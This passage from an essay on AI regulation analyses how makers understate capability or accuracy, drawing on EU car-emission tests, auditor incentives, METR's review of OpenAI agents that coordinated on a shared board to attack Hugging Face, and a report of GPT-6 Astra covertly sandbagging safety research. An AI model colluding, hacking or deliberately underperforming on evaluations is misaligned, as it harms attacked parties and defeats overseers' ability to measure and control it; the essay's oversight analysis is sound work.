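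AI incident rules have no clear counterpart to this. An understated accuracy figure may breach the AI Act's duty to state the expected level of accuracy, but it triggers no incident report. An authority would have to find the error on its own, because a hospital that rejected the tool over the low figure has no later price from which to measure its loss.

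## Measurement by outsiders

An authority doesn't have to rely on a maker's own figure if somebody else can measure the product. If the authority judges a triage tool by its measured accuracy of 92%, the maker can't lower the standard by declaring 88.7%. How well this works depends on who chooses the test, who runs it, what access the testers get, how hard they try to bring out the system's best performance, and whether their result replaces the declared figure or only checks it. The European Union replaced declared figures with measured ones when it set limits on carbon dioxide (CO2) from new cars.

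### Carbon dioxide from new cars

The EU limits the average CO2 emissions of the new cars that each manufacturer sells. The old laboratory test, the NEDC, dated from the 1970s, and its loose conditions helped manufacturers get low readings. By 2017 the gap between official figures and real-world emissions had reached almost 40%, according to *2025 and 2030 CO2 emission targets for Light Duty Vehicles* (Suarez, Komnos and colleagues, 2023), a report from the European Commission's research centre.

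A more realistic test, the WLTP, replaced the NEDC between 2017 and 2020. The same car usually gets a higher reading on the new test, so the EU had to convert each manufacturer's target. For 2021 to 2024 it used this formula, before adjusting for changes in the weight of the cars:

new target = old target × (average declared WLTP emissions in 2020 ÷ average NEDC emissions in 2020)

In 2020 manufacturers still had to meet the old target on the old test, so declaring high WLTP emissions carried no penalty that year and would loosen their targets for the next four. The rules barred them from declaring less than the measured value but set no upper limit. Because high emissions count as poor performance, a manufacturer that overstated its CO2 emissions was underclaiming.

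Suppose a manufacturer's old target and its NEDC average are both 95 grams per kilometre, and its cars average 110 grams on the new test. Its new target will then equal the average it declares on the new test. If it declares 115 instead of 110, it can declare the actual 110 from 2021 and be five grams below its target without improving its cars.

The research centre noticed inflated figures early. Agence Europe reported on them in July 2018, after the campaign group Transport & Environment disclosed internal Commission documents. One of these, described in the group's *European Commission finds evidence of car industry manipulating WLTP tests*, explains how manufacturers inflated the values. It also warns that this would weaken the targets proposed for 2025 and 2030, which were percentage cuts from a baseline. Manufacturers denied any trickery. Transport & Environment estimated in *Ending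 the cheating and collusion* that adding ten grams to the WLTP results would cancel more than half of the fuel savings expected by 2025.

Regulation (EU) 2019/631 (European Union, 2025) set the 2025 emissions target for cars at 15% below a baseline that the Commission had to calculate from measured emissions, not declared ones. Suarez and colleagues did the calculation and found that declared emissions in 2020 averaged 4.8% above measured ones. The measured values gave a baseline of 110.1 grams and a target of 93.6. With the declared values, the target would have been about 98 grams, and manufacturers would have avoided over a quarter of the required cut.

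Some of the 4.8% was probably an honest safety margin. Manufacturers declare more than they measure so that production cars don't fail later checks, and Suarez and colleagues consider this justifiable. But Hyundai and Kia needed less than 2% on average, while Ford's German company and Seat added more than 6%. The figures can't show how much of the difference was caution and how much was an attempt to raise the targets.

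After the law changed, the targets for 2021 to 2024 still depended on declared values, and the manufacturers themselves submitted the measured values. Measured values were missing for 389,045 cars, and Suarez and colleagues could fill in about half of them from other official records. They also excluded 74,841 cars whose measured emissions were higher than the declared ones, a result the rules don't allow.

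Using measured values removes anything a manufacturer adds after the test, but it doesn't correct for how the test was run. For example, testing a car with a fuel-saving feature switched off also produces a high measured value. According to the European Commission, national authorities must now verify the official WLTP figures by testing cars already on the road. These test results don't replace the declared figures.

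### How many patients a test needs

The authority could begin an outside test of the triage tool by picking past patients at random from several hospitals' records, so that the maker can't choose easy ones. An independent laboratory would run the version of the tool that hospitals use, set up as the manual instructs. Doctors who hadn't seen the tool's rankings would decide which patients were urgent, and the laboratory would count how many patients the tool had sorted correctly.

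The authority needs enough patients to tell a tool that is 92% accurate from one that is only as good as the declared 88.7%. Let p₀ be the declared accuracy and p₁ the true one. Suppose the authority accepts a 5% risk of concluding that an 88.7% tool is better than declared, and wants an 80% chance of recognising a 92% tool. On a bell curve, these two requirements correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard deviations. The number of patients needed is

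n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

The square roots are 0.3166 for the declared accuracy and 0.2713 for the true one, so

n = [(0.521 + 0.228) ÷ 0.033]² = 22.7² ≈ 515

If the tool sorts about 91% or more of the 515 patients correctly, the authority can conclude that it is better than its maker declared. Larger understatements take far fewer patients to detect. The authority would need about 136 patients if the maker had declared 85%, and about 4,900 if the maker had declared 91%.

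A result of 92% from 515 patients has a margin of error of about 2.3 points either way. If all the patients came from one quarter, a low score could also reflect a bad quarter rather than a bad tool, so the authority should include patients from several. To test the tool on emergencies alone, the authority would need to go through about 5,150 records to find 515 urgent patients, if one patient in ten is urgent.

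A hospital has a list of patients to sample from, but a general-purpose model has no equivalent list of cases. Suppose a model handles 98% of requests for emails well but only 70% of legal questions. If nine in ten requests are for emails and the rest are legal questions, its overall success rate is about 95%. If the requests are split evenly, the rate is 84%. Both numbers are correct, so a developer that wanted to report a low success rate could choose a sample with more legal questions. Only the developer has full records of what people ask, and next year's users may ask for different things.

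A sample of similar questions is also less informative than its size suggests. If a tester writes 515 variations on ten legal problems, the score mostly measures how the model handles those ten problems. An authority can avoid some of these difficulties by testing one declared use at a time, with questions from people who use the model for that purpose.

Random samples of tasks don't suit tests for dangerous abilities, because an attacker won't choose tasks at random. The tester wants to know the most the model can do, and the result depends on the tester's skill and access. A low score from an outsider may therefore be no more accurate than one from the developer.

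### Who chooses and pays the tester

An outside tester may report a convenient number to keep a client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied this problem at industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution had been required to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year.

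The system had many safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, an audit firm could keep the same client for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants chose and paid their auditors, and an audit could cost as little as $200 to $300, often less than it cost to take and analyse the samples. Some auditors apparently didn't take all the readings they reported.

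Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose half of the plants in each of two regions for a new auditing system. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditors from a central pool, with a fixed fee high enough to cover the work. Independent technicians repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

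Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant's pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they showed compliance without looking suspiciously good. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

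Because each plant got the whole package, the experiment can't show which part mattered most. Duflo and colleagues compared the two years and found weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

An AI developer that wants a score of 48 when new safeguards begin at 50 is like a factory owner who wants a pollution reading just under the limit. AI would be easier to check in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for a second team to test, while a factory's emissions change from week to week. The second team would need to work out its own way of getting the best from the model, because repeating a weak test would only confirm the low score. Assigning testers at random would be harder, since few organisations have the skills to test the most advanced models, and the developers decide which of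 them get access.

### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, encountered several of these problems in August 2026. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about the terms of the investigation.

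Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. OpenAI had planned only one two-day visit, but invited them back when they pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records.

OpenAI set the scope. The investigators looked almost entirely at events from 7 to 13 July and answered seven agreed questions. Greenblatt (2026), Redwood's member of the team, lists in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* what they couldn't examine, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had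 recently asked for more: it wanted companies to log such incidents and investigate how the agents' motives arose from training, ideally with independent researchers in charge.

The investigators also couldn't run the internal model responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI had shut it down and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators had to rely on AI agents to read the records because there were so many, and METR calls these agents "often-unreliable". Readers who discussed *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong noted that METR had mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken a small part in the attack.

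OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also acknowledges that some drafting and editing decisions were influenced by its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, but it stands by its findings.

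One LessWrong reader argued that nobody should call METR's report independent, because METR's access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. That incentive is real, and refusing payment doesn't remove it. But the report was unflattering to OpenAI. METR found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had used a shared message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. A report with these findings and a clear account of its limits is worth much more than OpenAI's version alone.

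The findings also matter for elicitation, because the agents together reached some goals that none could have reached alone. A tester who gives each task to a single agent may therefore underestimate what the same model can do in a large group, even if the tester and the developer are both honest.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued in September that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo noted that some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses internally before release, and that many of them depend on the company's monitoring and procedures. It wanted evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access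 as employees.

Anthropic had already promised stronger outside assessment, and on 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-level access. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also said evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

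OpenAI announced its first agreements a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine their own training or oversight. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) states that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo explain publicly what conditions and limits it worked under. This right makes a narrow investigation less misleading, because readers can see which questions Apollo couldn't ask.

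Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to look for deception, manipulation and cheating by its models. Checking the developer's tests is useful because one flawed test can produce low scores for several models in a row. A separate team would miss the flaw if it only compared a declared score with the company's records.

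The pilot gives evaluators less access than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes it as much more restrictive than employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI let them in voluntarily. This also means OpenAI can decide how much access to give. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, including giving companies time to fix problems before publication. A delay is reasonable when a finding would help attackers. But if a developer can use that time to rewrite its declared specification, the assessor should publish the original version too.

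### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside evaluators need employees who can tell them which records exist and which tests went wrong. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely its staff could do this. The company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody had given him more details.

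OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Before this statement, the researchers had posted a letter to the company's safety oversight groups. They wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing materials, and that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

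The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company can have good reasons to punish a leak, and OpenAI may be unable to describe a sensitive leak in public. Whatever happened, an employee who doesn't know what counts as sensitive will probably tell an evaluator less. Clear written rules would help, particularly if evaluators could see them and ask someone outside the company to settle disputes. OpenAI's November announcement includes protocols for talking with employees and resolving disputes, so the company has at least recognised the need for such rules.

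### What governments can demand

A government can test a model without depending on the developer's goodwill if the law gives it access. For years, government institutes mostly relied on agreements with developers. In 2024, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to work with the US AI Safety Institute on research and testing. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose researchers helped run the experiments on detecting sandbagging, also tests advanced models.

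Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under Article 92 of the AI Act. It can do so if the information it has requested from a developer isn't enough to judge the developer's compliance with the law, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

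These powers address two of the problems in Gujarat, because the developer neither chooses the tester nor decides whether the test goes ahead. They don't guarantee a good test, because the Commission still needs people who know how to get the best performance from a model, and many of them work for the companies or for evaluators that depend on the companies for access. Article 92 supports a check on the developer, but it doesn't make the Commission's result the official figure for a model's capability, and the developer's own documents remain in use.

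### Cost, secrecy and bad tests

Testing the triage tool would be cheap compared with what the maker can gain by underclaiming. If two doctors each spent ten minutes on each of the 515 patients, they would need about 172 hours in total. At €150 an hour, that would cost about €26,000, plus the cost of collecting the records. In the earlier example, the maker gained about €571,000 a quarter by declaring 88.7% instead of 92%. An authority that couldn't afford to test every tool could test a random fifth of them, as the technicians did with pollution readings in Gujarat. No maker would know in advance whether its tool would be tested.

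Advanced models cost much more to study. METR used $400,000 of computing to investigate about a week of activity, not counting the investigators' time. That amount is still less than 0.1% of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered by California's SB 53. The shortage of skilled evaluators is probably a bigger obstacle than the money.

Secrecy is a more serious objection. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. But this is also an argument for outside evaluators, who can examine the secret material and publish their conclusions. When the question is whether a model exceeds a capability threshold, the public mainly needs to know the answer, how the evaluators tested the model and whether anything prevented them from testing it properly. The evaluators can report all of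 this without explaining how to make a weapon.

Tests also become less useful over time. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and once every good model scores close to 100%, the scores no longer show which model is better. Hospitals see new patients every day, so an authority can always get new cases for testing the triage tool. But evaluators of general-purpose models have to keep writing new tasks and hold them in secret.

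Faulty tasks can make a model look weaker than it is. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, which contained tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way. A LessWrong reader cites the METR report's estimate that this was true of about 30% to 40% of the target programs. If so, a model that solved every solvable task as intended would score 60% to 70%. If a safety framework set its threshold at 50%, a model would have to solve between 71% and 83% of the solvable tasks to reach it. Testers can reduce this error by having experts check that each task is solvable, though this gets harder as the tasks approach the limits of what experts can do.

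Weak elicitation is the hardest problem to fix because outsiders often have less access than the developer. If they can use only the public version of a model, its safeguards will make it refuse many dangerous tasks, which will lower its score. A rule that replaced the developer's figure with this score could make the official figure less accurate.

Replacing the declared figure with an outside result makes more sense when the figure is an average over a known group, such as the triage tool's accuracy across hospital patients. For a dangerous ability, a successful test shows that the model can do something, but a failed one may only show that the tester didn't find the right method. An authority should therefore use the highest credible result, whether it comes from the developer or an outsider. If the developer's test gives 48% and an outside team gets 61% on the same tasks, the model can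 score at least 61%. An outside score of 40% wouldn't be a reason to lower the developer's 48%.

### Declaring the assumptions behind a test

A low score is reassuring only if the test could have detected the ability it was meant to measure. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose requiring developers to publish and defend the assumptions behind their tests. Independent experts would then review the arguments.

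Suppose a developer reports that its model can't help an amateur make a biological weapon, because the model failed a set of laboratory questions. The developer assumes that it has thought of all the important ways someone could misuse the model. It also assumes that a model that fails the questions couldn't help with the real task in some other way, and that its testers got the best performance out of the model. Under the proposal, the developer would have to state and justify each assumption.

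If the testers had allowed only one attempt per question, the developer would have to explain why one was enough. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that testers may need versions of the model without safety training, and permission to train it further, while the public gets only a monitored version. Testers would then have an advantage over most attackers, so their failure to elicit a capability would be more convincing.

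Developers also use tests to predict whether their next model will be dangerous, which requires more assumptions. They look for simpler abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. For example, they expect a model to be able to write basic programs before it can write sophisticated malware. This works only if the simpler abilities appear early enough for developers to notice them before the dangerous ones arrive. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can yet justify these assumptions rigorously.

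They are also doubtful about tests for models that might act dangerously on their own. When the worry is human misuse, testers can compare their efforts with what a skilled attacker could do. An autonomous model, however, might find methods no person would think of, or deliberately do badly on the test. Two years after the proposal, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had covertly underperformed on safety research, so the second concern is no longer only theoretical.

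Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to stop development when the assumptions behind a safety claim aren't well supported. Under their proposal, a missing or vague justification would count against the developer. A developer could no longer test lazily, describe the test in general terms, and benefit from the low score.

Stopping development is a severe penalty for failing to justify an assumption, and Barnett and Thiergart themselves say that such assumptions often can't be justified at present. Taken literally, the rule could halt most work on advanced AI. They accept that consequence, but many governments wouldn't. A regulator could still require developers to declare and justify their assumptions, but with a milder penalty. It could treat a model as above the capability threshold until its developer gives good reasons to trust the low score. The developer could continue working once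 it had added the safeguards.

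## Rules that make underclaiming pay less

An outside test can show that a triage tool is 92% accurate, but there are too few skilled testers to check every AI system. An authority can also change the trigger rule so that the tool's maker gains less by declaring 85%. Most such changes either stop using the maker's own specification as the standard or limit what the maker can write in it. A Soviet bonus scheme suggests another approach, in which the authority pays makers to declare what they really expect.

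### Harm and near misses

Under a rule triggered by harm, like the OECD's definition, developers no longer benefit from claiming a low figure, using vague wording or listing few uses. But the authority learns of a problem only after somebody has been hurt. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A rule limited to harm would have missed that 82%.

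Wei and Heim therefore use a working definition of an incident that includes near misses. It covers any event that caused harm or could have done so. If the tool ranks a heart attack patient low but a nurse treats the patient in time, the event counts as an incident whether the maker declared 92% or 85%.

The words "could have" are hard to apply, and Wei and Heim don't present their definition as ready for use. In a hospital network that sees 10,000 patients a quarter, a tool that is 92% accurate misjudges 800 of them, and most of those errors could have hurt someone in the wrong circumstances. If the authority wants reports of only the serious errors, the maker will usually decide which errors are serious.

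Companies have exploited unclear thresholds before. When American carmakers weren't sure which documents about safety defects they had to give the road safety regulator, some denied that the defects existed or that they affected safety. One later recalled cars for the problem it had denied. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole received 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about breaches. A near-miss rule thus replaces arguments about what the maker promised with arguments about what might have happened.

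Most near-miss systems avoid some of these arguments by being voluntary and not punishing those who report. In American aviation, NASA collects the reports because it doesn't regulate airlines. It removes names, and the aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined a similar system for railways. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, since they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Without a penalty, a developer has no reason to underclaim, though it may also have little reason to report.

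### What people may reasonably expect

European consumer law sets a minimum that doesn't depend only on the seller's promises. The EU's Digital Content Directive, which has applied since 2022, covers software that consumers pay for with money or, in most cases, with personal data. The software must match the contract and perform as well as is normal for its type and as the consumer can reasonably expect, given the seller's advertising.

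Suppose a seller promises only that its translation app will "help with foreign languages", and the app translates "contains nuts" on a menu as "without nuts". The seller can't rely on the vague promise if ordinary translation apps get such phrases right. Declaring a low accuracy wouldn't protect the seller either.

A seller can still go below the minimum if it tells the consumer specifically which feature falls short and the consumer expressly and separately accepts this. A separate box to tick can be enough, but a sentence in the terms of use isn't. This is much better than a blanket disclaimer because the seller has to name the weakness while the consumer can still decide not to buy. It works less well if the app shows ten boxes before first use, since most people will tick them all without reading.

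The test also depends on a settled idea of what is normal. Translation apps have existed for years, but if only two companies sell software that negotiates rents, a court has little to compare them with. The directive entitles consumers to a repair, a lower price or a way out of the contract. It doesn't require incident reports or protect a hospital that buys a triage tool, so an AI authority would have to write the same test into its own trigger rule.

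The EU's new Product Liability Directive will give injured patients more help. It applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts will consider the maker's instructions, but also how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. The directive's preamble adds that a maker can't escape liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect, which many drug makers seem to attempt with their labels.

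In the heart attack case, the maker's 85% figure would therefore be a weak defence, because the patient never agreed to it and no contract can remove his right to claim compensation from the maker. If a recruitment system rejects a job applicant because of her sex, the directive is less useful to her, since it covers injury and damage to property or data but not discrimination alone.

Nobody knows yet how many mistakes courts will accept from software that is bound to make some. If experienced nurses sort 88% of patients correctly, a court might find a tool that sorts 85% correctly defective, or accept it because it works faster. A maker may not learn the answer until years after the injury. In the meantime it might keep a useful product off the market, a loss that a clear declared figure avoids.

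### Flaws that the documents don't mention

After the panel at DEF CON changed OLMo's model card to disclaim legal advice, invented court cases no longer contradicted the card. They might still count as a flaw under the definition in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which covers anything that allows a violation of "an explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A lawyer could argue that every AI assistant has an implicit policy against inventing court cases, whatever its card disclaims. A developer would therefore gain less from vague wording or a short list of uses in its model card.

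FLARE-AI is an online form for reporting AI flaws, which its developers built after comparing 12 existing reporting systems and consulting 49 experts. Some existing systems have narrow or confusing limits on what they accept. Google's, for example, defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts reports of only three. FLARE-AI accepts reports of every kind of flaw and sorts them with three yes-or-no questions. The person reporting can send the same report to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once. If one developer rejects it because its documentation never ruled out the flaw, the other recipients will still have the report.

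But somebody has to decide what the implicit policy is. A user who dislikes a chatbot's answer about tax could claim that the developer has an implicit policy of political neutrality. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as a reportable flaw involves "normative choices" about how AI should behave. For now such disputes do developers little harm, because FLARE-AI is voluntary and they can't be fined over a report. If an authority attached fines to the same definition, developers could fairly object that they can't obey a rule nobody has written down. A broad definition is therefore better suited to collecting reports than to punishing companies. It also does little to stop developers from claiming a low accuracy figure, since no implicit policy sets whether a triage tool should be 85% or 92% accurate.

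The common-use clause in Cattell and colleagues' proposal has the narrower aim of making a developer answerable for widely adopted uses that its model card leaves out. The card would define "common" in advance, as a percentage of users or a number of deployments, and a review every three or six months would add uses that had passed the threshold.

Whether a use counts as common can depend on whether the threshold is a percentage or a number of users. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and two million of them ask it about their medicines. Bad answers to these questions would count as flaws if the threshold were one million users, but not if it were 5%. The developer, which holds the records of what people ask, could also divide questions about medicines into doses, side effects and combinations, each of which might fall below the threshold. An authority that adopted the clause would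 therefore need to define the categories itself. Cattell and colleagues suggest that an independent body could eventually keep a standard list of uses.

Their panel of independent adjudicators would handle reports about uses that seem common but aren't on the card. It would check how common the use is and how serious the harm is, and ask the developer about technical limits. It could then accept the report immediately, recommend a change to the card, or have the flaw published even though it remains out of scope. If a developer claimed that a report rested on unrepresentative examples, the panel could ask for the developer's confidential data to check the claim.

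A developer gains little from leaving popular uses off the card if such a panel can add them back. It can still state a low figure, because the panel compares the model with the card. Even where the card allows no error, the panel might not recognise a report of an error that falls within industry standards. Developers may also respond to the clause by making their models refuse. If a company becomes responsible for how its model answers two million people's questions about medicines, it can pay for better answers or, more cheaply, block the subject.

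### Specifications that a regulator approves

Operators of American nuclear plants also report failures against written specifications, but they can't settle the wording alone. Under rules that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used for decades, an operator proposes technical specifications based on its safety analysis, and the commission reviews them and makes them part of the plant's licence. The specifications set, for example, how many emergency pumps must work and how long the plant may run with one out of service. If the operator can't repair the pump in time, it has to shut the reactor down and report the shutdown. It must also report some dangerous events, such as serious damage to the barriers that contain radioactive material, regardless of the specifications.

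An operator that wants a looser limit has to apply for a licence change and justify it. Similarly, a triage maker whose tests showed 92% would have to explain to a reviewer why it wanted to declare only 85%. The reviewer could also reject a claim too vague to check. But approval limits underclaiming only if reviewers look for claims that are too modest, and medical device reviewers mostly look for claims that are too bold.

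Even with approval, a later edit can sometimes hide an earlier failure. Operators generally have to report running a plant in a condition its specifications prohibited, but they are excused if the commission loosened the specification before they discovered the problem. The commission at least knows about the edit, having approved it.

Speed is a bigger obstacle for AI. The United States has fewer than 100 power reactors, and most have been running for decades. An AI developer may update its software every month, and if every update needed approval, urgent repairs would be delayed too. The FDA already lets makers of AI medical devices get some planned changes approved in advance. An AI authority could go further and require approval only when a developer wants to lower a declared figure or exclude a use. Improvements would then go through at once, but developers would have more reason to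 fear the ratchet effect, because a developer unsure that an improvement would last would hesitate to declare it if it needed permission to lower the figure again.

### Filling in the blanks

A cheaper option is to require every maker to fill in the same fields. For a triage tool, these might be the metric, the patients it applies to, the expected result and the level the tool should reach in 95% of quarters. The maker in the earlier model would enter 92% as the expected result and 88.7% as the level for 95% of quarters. It could keep its safety margin, but it could no longer present 88.7% as the expected result without making a false statement. It would also be harder for makers to be vague, since they couldn't enter "helps nurses set priorities" where a percentage is required.

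The metric needs its own field because a tool can have high overall accuracy and still miss most emergencies. If one patient in ten is urgent, a tool that marked every patient as non-urgent would be 90% accurate. A tool that was 92% accurate could miss 80 of the 100 urgent patients in every thousand, if all its errors were missed emergencies. The form should therefore have separate entries for how many urgent patients the tool catches and how many others it wrongly sends to the front of the queue.

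A maker can also understate its product by choosing an unusual population. Suppose the tool sorts 84% of patients over 75 correctly and 94% of everyone else, and the older group is a fifth of the total. Its overall accuracy is 92%, but the maker could truthfully enter 84% and name only patients over 75 as the population tested. The authority can prevent this by requiring results for the whole population the tool is meant to serve, with subgroups listed underneath.

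A form can require numbers without ensuring that they are right. European device makers already have to quantify expected side effects to avoid reporting each case individually, and they still have a reason to overstate the rate. A form works best when the authority can compare it with the maker's own test reports. It is also harder to design a form for a general-purpose model with thousands of uses. A developer that had to complete the form for every use it listed might list very few, so the form would work better alongside a common-use clause.

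### A drop from past performance

An authority that measures a tool regularly can ignore the declared figure and look for a decline. Suppose the triage tool averages 92% over its first eight quarters, with the usual standard deviation of two points. Both that average and each new result vary by chance, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of

√(2² + 2²/8) ≈ 2.1 points

The authority could investigate whenever a quarter's result is at least 3.5 points below the average. A tool whose performance hadn't declined would trigger an investigation in about 5% of quarters. If the tool's true average fell to 90%, it would trigger one in about 24% of quarters, almost exactly as often as it would miss a declared figure of 88.7%. Comparing a whole year's average with that of the first two years would raise the chance of detection to about 50%, with the same 5% risk of a false alarm.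 Declaring less wouldn't help the maker, because its declaration would no longer matter.

This trigger can't detect a tool that was bad from the start, and a new product has no history. It can also miss a slow decline if the authority keeps updating the average. Suppose the tool loses half a point every quarter, and the authority always compares it with its average over the previous eight quarters. The tool will typically be only about 2.3 points below that average, so most quarters will pass, even though it will have lost six points after three years. A fixed starting average solves this, but it becomes unfair if the hospital later takes in patients who are harder to judge.

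Makers would also have a reason to perform badly at first. In *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), Weitzman distinguished two problems with targets. A manager who expects to be judged against a target understates what the factory can do. The manager also has a reason to produce less, because good results raise later targets, which is known as the ratchet effect. A trigger based on past performance removes the first problem but may create the second. A triage maker with an improved version ready might hold it back until the first eight quarters were over, leaving patients with the worse one in the meantime.

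### Paying for an accurate declaration

Weitzman analyses a bonus scheme that the Soviet Union introduced in 1971 to deal with the first problem. Planners gave each enterprise a provisional target, which the enterprise could raise or lower. Its bonus depended on the target it chose and how close it came to that target.

Applied to AI, the scheme would work as follows. The maker declares a level d, and an independent body later measures the actual result, y. The authority pays b for every declared point. It adds a smaller amount, a, for every point by which the result exceeds the declaration, and subtracts a larger amount, c, for every point by which it falls short:

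payment = b × d + a × (y − d), if y is at least d

payment = b × d − c × (d − y), if y is below d

Suppose a is 1, b is 2 and c is 5, and the maker knows its tool will score 92. If it declares 92, it receives 184. If it declares 90, it receives 180 plus 2 for the surplus, or 182. If it declares 94, it receives 188 minus 10 for the shortfall, or 178. Declaring the true score earns the most because each declared point adds 2, while each surplus point adds only 1 and each missing point subtracts 5.

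A real maker doesn't know its result in advance. Let F(d) be the chance that the result falls below d, and suppose the maker considers raising its declaration slightly. If the result turns out above d, the maker gains b for each extra declared point but loses a, because the surplus is smaller. If the result turns out below d, it gains b but loses c. The maker should keep raising d until the two possibilities balance:

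(b − a) × (1 − F(d)) = (c − b) × F(d)

Rearranging this gives

F(d) = (b − a) ÷ (c − a)

The best declaration is therefore a fixed percentile of the maker's own forecast, and the authority chooses the percentile when it sets the three rates. If a, b and c are 1, 2 and 5, F(d) is 0.25. The triage tool has a mean of 92% and a standard deviation of two points, so the maker should declare about 90.7%, a level it will miss one time in four. If the authority raises b to 3, F(d) becomes 0.5 and the maker should declare 92%. The Soviet rules required a to be at least 30% below b, and c at least 30% above it. At those limits, F(d) is also 0.5.

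The authority can also ask for a cautious figure on purpose. If it sets b at 1.2, F(d) is 5% and the maker should declare 88.7%, the same figure as in the earlier model. This time everybody knows the tool should reach that level in 95% of quarters, so hospitals won't mistake it for an average.

The scheme also discourages the claims of 100% that appeared in the earlier model, where the penalty for failure was the same however large the shortfall. Here each further point of exaggeration adds to the penalty. The maker also has a reason to repair a tool that is falling behind if it can recover a lost point for less than c.

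Weitzman shows that a risk-averse company will declare less than the formula suggests. A start-up that couldn't survive one bad quarter might declare 90% even if the rates were meant to make it declare 92%. The authority won't know how risk-averse the start-up is, so it can't fully correct for this.

The ratchet effect doesn't disappear either. Soviet planners were supposed to fix the rates for five years, which weakened the link between this year's output and the next target, but enterprises still expected good results to bring harder targets eventually. Snowberger (1977), in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, extended the analysis to two periods to study this effect. Weitzman thought the scheme clever but wanted to see how it worked in practice. According to university lecture slides by Grigoriadis, it didn't work, because planners raised the targets of enterprises that had revealed what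 they could do. Slides are weak evidence for how a national reform turned out, though the explanation fits the theory.

### What could serve as payment

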